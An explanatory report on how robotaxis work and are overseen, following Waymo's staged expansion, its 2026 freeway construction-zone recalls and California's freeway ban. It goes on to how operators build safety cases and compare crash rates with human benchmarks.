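# What robotaxi failures teach about deploying autonomous AI systems

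## How robotaxis work and who oversees them

A robotaxi is a self-driving car for hire with no human driver inside. Riders order one through an app, and some models have no steering wheel. Companies in the United States and China have run robotaxis on public roads for several years. The largest American operator, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, was providing more than 500,000 rides a week by September 2026, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). Robotaxis are the most mature example of machine-learning systems that act in public space without a person at the controls.

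AI agents are a newer and less settled case. An AI agent is a general AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It may read files, run code, send messages or spend money. Its user can give it a task that its developer never listed or tested, whereas a robotaxi only drives, on roads its operator chose beforehand.

### One trip

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Before a robotaxi moves, its ADS has to establish where the car is. Waymo surveys streets in advance and builds a detailed map of lanes, curbs, signs and signals. The ADS can then match sensor readings against that map to locate the car far more precisely than ordinary satellite navigation would.

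The ADS then has to sense what is around the car. Cameras record shape and color, and the ADS needs color to tell a red light from a green one. Lidar units send out laser pulses and time the echoes. Light travels about a foot in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 300 billionths has bounced off something about 150 feet away. Radar measures distance and speed, and it works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog. Waymo combines all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Engineers train neural networks on very large numbers of examples to turn these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.

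At 30 miles per hour, the ADS has to estimate where things will be next as well as where they are now. For each nearby road user, it computes several possible paths over the next few seconds and how likely each one is. For example, a cyclist approaching a double-parked van from behind will probably swing out into the lane, but may brake instead.

The planning software compares candidate paths for the car. It weighs collision risk, traffic law, comfort and progress toward the destination, which often conflict. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who cuts in aggressively. An ADS can detect the maneuver accurately and still respond badly, because braking hard may cause a rear-end collision. Once the planner has chosen a path, control software converts it into steering, throttle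 and brake commands and corrects the car when it drifts. The cycle repeats many times a second, with each new plan replacing the last.

This division into sensing, prediction, planning and control is a simplification, and it fits newer systems less well because developers have been merging the steps into larger neural networks. In an "end-to-end" design, one network turns sensor data into a driving decision, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes failures hard to foresee, and that failures can occur during routine driving as well as in unusual situations.

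Training methods have also moved on. The Chinese operator Pony.ai first trains its system in basic driving skills, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the system drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions according to the results. The company's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), present this later stage as the only way past the limits of human driving data and as the solution to the "long tail", the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. These claims warrant caution because the company is describing its own product to investors.

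### When the car cannot continue

Eventually, an ADS encounters something it cannot handle, such as a failed sensor or a flooded street. A test car often carries a safety driver, who must take over when the ADS makes a mistake. A robotaxi has nobody to take over, so the ADS must bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. Ideally the car stops in a parking space, but it may stop in a traffic lane.

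California's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to describe how the ADS reaches this condition. They must also explain how the car will come to a controlled stop if the ADS has failed too badly to manage it, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same document describes an October 2021 crash that helps explain the second requirement. A Pony.ai test car had a diagnostic function that could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for evidence that the car was in the wrong place. The ADS shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a street sign.

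A successful stop can also do harm. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority complained to the state about driverless cars that had stopped without warning and blocked travel lanes for minutes to hours. California calls the serious version "vehicle immobilization," in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. Operators must now report each case to the state, including how many minutes the car stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or stopped at the same time as others from the same company.

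Remote staff can often get a stopped car moving again. In remote assistance, a worker gives the car advice or permission while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. If a car has stopped at a row of traffic cones, for example, the worker might check its camera images and confirm that the left lane is open. The ADS then plans the path and drives it. In remote driving, the worker controls the steering and speed directly, which makes network delay much more dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 22 feet in half a second, so a remote driver whose video arrives half a second late is seeing the road from 22 feet back. The same delay is acceptable when a worker is answering a question about a stationary car.

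### Where the car may drive

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers have designed an ADS. In June 2022, for example, California first allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and at up to 30 miles per hour. The permit excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

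Waymo's ODD in the same region grew much larger and came to include freeways such as Highway 101 and Highway 280. An ODD starts as an engineering decision, but a regulator can narrow it. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways but let it keep serving city streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited two incidents: the entry of three Waymo cars into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and an encounter with Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280.

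SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the ODD to separate the upper levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. Level 1 automates steering or speed and Level 2 automates both, but the human must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the ADS drives within its ODD, and the human may look away but has to take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4, where the ADS drives within its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. Level 5 would work wherever a human could drive, but nobody has built it.

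### Who oversees them

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for vehicles, collects crash reports from ADS companies, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body, investigates selected crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The California DMV issues the permits companies need to test and deploy driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether those companies may run a passenger service and charge for it.

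A company therefore needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell a driverless ride in San Francisco. At the federal level, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and NHTSA mostly steps in after a problem has appeared. But a company needs NHTSA's approval beforehand if it wants an exemption from the standards, for instance because its car has no steering wheel.

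### The industry in late 2026

Fleet counts come from documents written for other purposes, and they do not all measure the same thing. Waymo's count comes from two recalls, which are formal safety-defect filings, made days after California barred robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The filings cover every driverless vehicle the company has (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The best evidence for Tesla is the Texas register of driverless vehicles, which IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) describes.

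The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide publish their own fleet counts in their quarterly results, WeRide's in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives cities and distance for Baidu's service, Apollo Go, but no fleet size. Amazon's Zoox has a federal ceiling, according to *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026).

| Operator | Robotaxis | Main places | Source |
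|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026) | 15 US cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta | Rivers; Paoletto; Waymo |
| Tesla | 1,507 on the Texas register (November 17) | Austin, Dallas | IT之家 |
| Zoox | Exemption allows up to 2,500 a year | Las Vegas, San Francisco | Popa for the ceiling |
| Baidu Apollo Go | No count given | 30 cities, some for testing only | 杨 |
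| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 30) | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai | Pony AI |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (October 31) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai | WeRide |

Tesla's number needs the most care because a car on the Texas register does not necessarily carry passengers. Of the 1,507 vehicles, 773 were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, and the rest were Model Y cars. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Cybercab count had reached 1,107 by the end of November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. On November 17, Tesla had 186 more vehicles on the register than Waymo. In October, however, Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week nationally, although Tesla had driven more in Austin for one week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

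Total distances are just as hard to compare. Waymo reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and bases its published crash record on those miles. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December but did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It is also unclear whether Baidu's total of more than 390 million kilometers, or about 240 million miles, includes supervised driving.

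Zoox is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, it received the first US exemption to allow paid rides in a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel. It planned to start charging in Las Vegas the following month, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reports that its San Francisco rides were still free in September.

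The Chinese companies are growing at home and abroad. Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026. It has joined two zones in Guangzhou into a single service area of more than 1,000 square kilometers, and in September it began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. Baidu runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong.

WeRide earned more than 90% of its third-quarter robotaxi revenue outside China, although only about 600 of its robotaxis, roughly a quarter, are in the Middle East. It also offers rides in Singapore and the canton of Zurich, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). In these markets, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and handle the other operations. Several companies may therefore share responsibility for a single ride in Abu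 Dhabi, which is rarely the case for a Waymo ride in Phoenix.

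## Expanding in stages, and pulling back

Robotaxi companies enter a new city in steps, each exposing the cars to a little more risk. The company uses what it learns from each step to decide whether to take the next one, and it can go back a step if something goes wrong. Waymo's freeway service, a well-documented test of this method, opened to the public in November 2025, stopped in May 2026, restarted in June and stopped again in November.

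### The usual steps

Waymo's process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto. Companies across the industry follow much the same order. Staff first drive the streets manually to build the map. The automated driving system (ADS) then drives with a safety driver on board, and engineers study each takeover, often by simulating what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. This testing exposes mistakes that a trained person notices in time, but it gives much weaker evidence about how the car behaves without a safety driver, because every takeover cuts the test short.

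The company then removes the safety driver. Some cars run empty at first, which shows whether the ADS can reach a minimal risk condition by itself and whether remote staff and retrieval crews can deal with a stranded car. Employees ride next, which adds pickups, drop-offs and doors opening into traffic. They tolerate mistakes and know what to report. Members of the public then ride to places and at hours that a test planner would never have chosen.

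Once the service is running, the company widens the operational design domain (ODD) to more streets, higher speeds and worse weather. Each change makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. A million miles in dry weather show very little about braking on snow. Engineers can study new conditions beforehand in simulation and on test tracks, but only the ones they have thought of.

Small trials also miss faults that will show up in a large service. Suppose a car meets a newly coned-off lane once in every 5,000 freeway miles, and the ADS mishandles one such closure in 50. A trial of 100,000 miles would include about 20 closures, with a two-in-three chance that the fault never appeared. A service that drives a million freeway miles a week would meet about 200 closures and mishandle about four. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can test carefully and still discover a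 fault only after expanding.

### From Chandler to 15 metropolitan areas

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It chose Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain, for its first driverless service. Invited residents of the Phoenix area began riding with safety drivers in April 2017, and that October Waymo started running some cars in Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. It launched a paid service in December 2018, but most of those cars still had a safety driver. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in an area of about 50 square miles.

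Later cities went faster:

| City | First driverless trips | Driverless rides open to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | October 2017 | October 2020 | 36 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Los Angeles | February 2023 | November 2024 | 21 months |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 months |

Waymo also opened in Atlanta in June 2025 and admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026.

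Much of what an ADS needs in one city carries over to the next, since traffic lights and pedestrians are broadly similar in Austin and Miami. But the shrinking gap is an imperfect measure of learning. The pandemic interrupted the Chandler service, and California required separate state approvals along the way, while Texas and Florida required far less. The dates also mark different stages of access, since Miami's is when the first public riders were admitted from a waiting list and San Francisco's is when the waiting list ended.

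### Onto the freeway

Unlike city streets, freeways have no crosswalks, traffic lights or oncoming cars, but their higher speeds make them hard for robotaxis. With firm braking, a car needs about 45 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 300 feet from 65, so the ADS has to recognize a hazard from much farther away. Stopping in response to a problem is also riskier on a freeway, because another vehicle may hit the robotaxi at full speed, while a robotaxi that stops in a city lane is usually a nuisance.

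Waymo's employees began taking driverless freeway rides around Phoenix in January 2024. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public 22 months later, in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and later added Miami.

The first reported problems came five months later. Waymo stated in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026, and that five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

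On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes.

A passenger in one such incident that month, identified as Mr. Slade, told a local television station that the car accelerated to 70 miles per hour along a construction lane, toward what looked like trucks, while nobody answered his and his partner's calls for help. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighborhood, according to The Washington Times (2026).

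In the filing, Waymo gave two causes: the ADS had failed to notice the construction zone "and/or" had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards." The first is a perception fault, as in the Phoenix incidents, where the cars did not recognize the closure signs. The second is a planning fault: the ADS may detect a row of cones and still choose the empty lane behind them because it rates the traffic ahead as more dangerous. Better cameras would not correct that choice. Waymo did not specify which hazards its cars had been avoiding or how much each fault contributed in May.

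Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. Sources give different dates for the recall. NHTSA's letter acknowledging it (2026) dates Waymo's report June 12, while NHTSA's first published version of the filing has a submission date of June 17. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) also gives June 17. The filing lists 13 incidents, but the board also considered "other events" that it did not describe.

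The recall was limited to 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS that could make driverless freeway trips. InsideEVs expected the company's new vans, which use a sixth-generation ADS, to be unaffected.

Waymo changed its software to recognize construction zones better and to rank them above other freeway hazards. A car that detected it might already be in a construction zone would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It started installing the software on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished updating the fleet on June 29.

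### The second failure

Waymo's next filing, recall 26E086, lists eight more incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company issued an update so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the filing that three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones after the update.

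Those three cars appear to be the ones that entered the Highway 101 closure near Burlingame, which led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. News reports disagree about the date, but November 9 is the best supported, which means that the update had failed within three days. Rivers takes that date from the recall documents, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, also places the incident in the previous week. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5, which would put the incident before the update, so it would be no evidence against the update.

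In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police during a traffic break on Highway 280, briefly using the shoulder, until they blocked it. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across every lane to hold vehicles back from a hazard ahead. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers who have never seen one still usually slow down and stay behind the patrol car. Potter and Rivers agree that the incident happened a day after the one in Burlingame, so the date was probably November 10.

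The DMV's November 11 restriction became public on November 17. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The agency also stressed that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 incidents. The DMV will keep the November restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and has set no timetable.

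Waymo had also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets by November 17, when Paoletto reported the change, though Hogan dates it to November 18. Potter says the company kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Those tests may be taking place outside California, since KQED describes the state's order as covering both testing and passenger service.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19 and announced it the next day. It covers all 4,488 cars in the driverless fleet, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo has no final remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. Wilkins attributes the description of the defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, to the DMV, but links to the federal filing.

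### Why the first fix did not hold

Waymo has not published a full explanation. As in May, cars entered lanes that workers had marked with cones, even though the June software was supposed to rank construction zones above other hazards. Engineers may have fixed how the ADS handled the situations they had recorded but left it unable to handle closures laid out differently.

The service had also changed since June. The autumn incidents involved sixth-generation cars as well as older ones. Austin appears in Potter's November list of places with freeway service but not in the June list in The Washington Times, which suggests that Waymo kept expanding after the first fix. More driving would produce more incidents even if the ADS handled closures no worse than before.

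Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," while the DMV called them recurring, and both descriptions could fit a fleet that gets almost every closure right. The incident counts may also overstate how many closures the fleet got wrong, because they count cars, and several cars can drive into the same closure, as three did near Burlingame.

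Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding objects that the traffic-break incident would probably not have ended badly. That is plausible but weak reassurance for a road crew. Workers rely on a closed lane being empty, and if the ADS detects them late, a car at freeway speed leaves them little time to get out of the way.

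The company also defends itself with its overall safety record. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and sharply reduce crashes that cause injuries. That could be true without settling whether the cars belonged on freeways, because for most of its history Waymo concentrated on surface streets, where its cars had little chance to meet a coned-off lane at 65 miles per hour. The 22 months of employee rides were much better evidence, but they did not prevent the failures.

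### How quickly a company can retreat

Pulling back worked much better than the repair did. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the May incidents, and California acted two days after Burlingame. Such speed was possible partly because Waymo owns every car. A manufacturer that has sold its cars must notify their owners and often wait for them to act, whereas Waymo can change where its whole fleet drives. Waymo had also pulled back that spring, after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater. By April 20, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the affected fleet, while engineers were still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

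Pulling back like this requires a boundary that software can enforce. A robotaxi company can easily enforce a ban on freeways because the map shows which roads are freeways. An AI agent's developer may find it harder to block one kind of task, since users can describe the same task in many ways.

A state's limit also applies only within that state, so California's order had no force in Phoenix or Miami, where the cars faced similar closures. Waymo had to decide for itself whether to stop there.

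A robotaxi company can't avoid some faults by restricting its cars to a smaller operating domain. On November 19, after a collision, Waymo filed a second recall of the same cars, this time over how they respond to police officers and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The ADS therefore has to keep following an instruction after the person who gave it is out of view, or it may treat the intersection as an ordinary one and start moving.

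Waymo finished that software update on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. Finishing the update doesn't prove that it fixed the problem, and NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Waymo could not have avoided the problem by keeping its cars off one type of road, because an officer may have to direct traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power cut. Hogan raises the possibility that an officer's detour could send a robotaxi onto a freeway it is not allowed to use, which would combine the problems behind the two recalls.

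## How operators judge that a car is safe enough

Under Waymo's published procedure, senior managers had to approve driverless freeway service before it opened. The company calls such an approval a readiness determination, a formal decision that a software release may drive without a human in a given domain. Operators make that decision before they have much driverless mileage in the new conditions, so they rely on an argument about how the car will behave. Crash statistics later help test that argument.

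### The safety case

Every car trip carries some risk, so engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries adopted safety cases before driverless car makers did, often after a fatal disaster.

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix," into narrower claims that engineers can check. Each needs evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo structures its safety case. For each method of assessment, the company has to argue that the pass mark is reasonable and that it has credible evidence of meeting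 it. Waymo's template also has columns for limitations and counterarguments, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

The table works through one small branch, with invented details.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | One software release, in one vehicle model, on the streets of one district |
| Claim | The car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks in this district |
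| Pass mark | The car fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters |
| Argument | Attentive human drivers fail more often than this, and the tests cover every type of crosswalk in the district |
| Evidence | 20,000 encounters with a safety driver on board and no failures, plus simulated encounters with children and with people hidden behind parked vans |
| Limitation | Only 300 of the real encounters happened at night in rain |
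| Counterargument | A good overall rate could hide repeated failures at one unusual crosswalk, so engineers also check each type separately |

If the car failed once in every 5,000 encounters, it would have only about a 2% chance of getting through 20,000 without a failure. The road evidence therefore supports the claim in general. It is much weaker for rainy nights, because a car that failed once in every 100 encounters would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. The operator could collect more evidence or keep the cars off the road on those nights.

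The standards and testing organization Underwriters Laboratories and the safety company Edge Case Research produced UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case should cover, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe how to design the car. Two companies could therefore both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

### How Waymo approves a release

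Waymo first explained its approval process publicly in 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company makes a new safety determination whenever it wants to use a new software version, change major hardware, remove the safety driver or significantly expand the operational design domain (ODD). Staff review the hardware, the driving behavior and the operations that support the car. To predict collision rates, they replay recorded drives in simulation with the new software and compare the results with a human benchmark.

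That benchmark was hard to choose. Waymo settled on a competent, safe driver, because a driving-license test covers only basic skills and a comparison with drunk or distracted drivers would set the bar too low. It then had to model how such a person would drive and how other road users would react to the simulated car. Webb and colleagues acknowledged a fair degree of uncertainty about both.

At the time, Waymo had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver. An average person would probably have driven that far without an injury crash, so the driverless record was almost useless as evidence of safety. The company had to rely on simulation, test tracks, engineering judgment and about 20 million miles of mostly supervised driving.

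Waymo's most detailed account, published five years later, is *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which lists twelve criteria for approving a release. Several concern the car's predicted performance, including collisions per million miles, compliance with traffic rules, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars get stuck. Others concern the company's work, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and resolved open safety issues on time.

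Three of the criteria would apply to the crosswalk example. The traffic-rule criterion covers whether the car yields when the law requires it. Collision-avoidance tests cover what happens when a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly. They compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. A separate review looks for patterns across all notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and other exposed road users.

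A designated expert oversees each method, recommends targets and reports on how the release performed. A committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board can also approve it with limits, which may exclude driving in a condition such as denser fog, slow the rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more of those miles in some cities than in others.

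No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The board weighs twelve kinds of result without a formula for combining them, so two careful boards could read the same reports and reach different decisions.

### What outsiders can check

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published its safety case framework as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the trucks drive proficiently, they fail safely, they keep improving, they withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. When Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, it also published a safety report describing its operating domain, remote assistance and cybersecurity.

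Outsiders can study the structure of the arguments in these documents, but the companies keep most of the evidence private. The evidence column in Waymo's template links to internal files, and the 2025 guidelines leave out the numerical targets. Liu and colleagues also criticize Waymo, Aurora and the former operator Cruise for limited disclosures and for making the details of their tests largely inaccessible.

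In Waymo's 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues argue that publishing the method first lets experts criticize it and reduces the suspicion that the company reports only flattering results. Favarò and colleagues added in 2025 that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum scores. Waymo (2025) also acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

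Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its automated driving system in each driver's place. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Waymo's reasons justify waiting to set industry-wide minimum scores, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold the targets the company already uses. Without those targets, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's approval of freeway driving included a test with coned-off lanes, or what score would have counted as a pass.

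Outside audits have covered only part of the safety case. Waymo reports that a third party audited its remote assistance program and found that it followed industry best practices. For the safety case itself, Waymo used internal certified safety experts who had not developed the methods they were describing, and then another independent but internal reviewer.

Liu and colleagues propose that a third party test the cars directly, without access to their software. One part of the test resembles a license test, with set situations of increasing difficulty. The other puts the ADS in simulated traffic that is more dangerous than normal, then corrects for the added danger. For example, if testers make sudden cut-ins 100 times as common as they are on real roads, they count each resulting crash as one-hundredth of a crash. This weighting estimates the ordinary crash rate with much less simulation,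 if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. The team has tried the method on an open-source Level 4 system.

### How many miles would be enough

An operator that relied on its driving record instead of these arguments would need to drive for a very long time to prove that the car is safe with respect to fatal crashes.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive so far that this chance falls to 5%:

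e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05) / *r*, or about 3 / *r*

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release.

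Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to that distance. But the formula assumes no fatal crashes. With one, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from the research organization RAND that demonstrating a 20% lower fatality rate would take 5 billion miles. It also criticizes earlier calculations for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes.

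At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo. In San Francisco that January, a speeding driver hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the rider. Someone else struck the Waymo in both cases, but both crashes count in a comparison that ignores fault.

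The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways and rural roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer match. On non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles from 2021 to 2024, or 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles. The study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the federal reports it covered, from July 2021 to December 2024.

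At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in exactly two, the difference would be encouraging but inconclusive, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a useful comparison of deaths. It does not publish a separate count of them, but includes them in a category of crashes that cause serious injury or worse.

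### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so operators can measure their rate sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Its human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and state traffic data. Compared with those benchmarks, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower at intersections, 92% lower for crashes with pedestrians, and 82% lower for both cyclist and motorcyclist crashes.

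The latest release, which covers the 271.3 million miles through June 2026, gives similar results:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

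The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. That difference is too large for chance alone to explain, even though three is a small number. If the cars' true rate were nine such crashes over that distance, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Results for individual cities can be much less certain. Waymo (2026) pointed out that its cars were in no serious crashes over their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with about 1.2 expected for a typical driver. A typical driver would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

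The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted for human drivers. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How fair the comparison is

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Its injury-crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86). But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reported reductions are 90% and 65%.

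Waymo raises the police-reported injury rate in these benchmarks by 47%, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which can raise the benchmark considerably because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts.

Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used whole urban areas. They found human injury-crash rates of 1.33 in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles. Increasing those rates by 47% gives 1.96 and 2.54, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, the same increase takes the rate from 1.27 to only 1.87, far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing the streets Waymo uses most with a much larger urban area.

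Even so, Waymo's San Francisco rate is about half the unadjusted human rate, although the two figures cover different years. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate under either benchmark, but the choice of benchmark can change the estimated reduction from about 50% to 90%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they do not depend on the 32% estimate.

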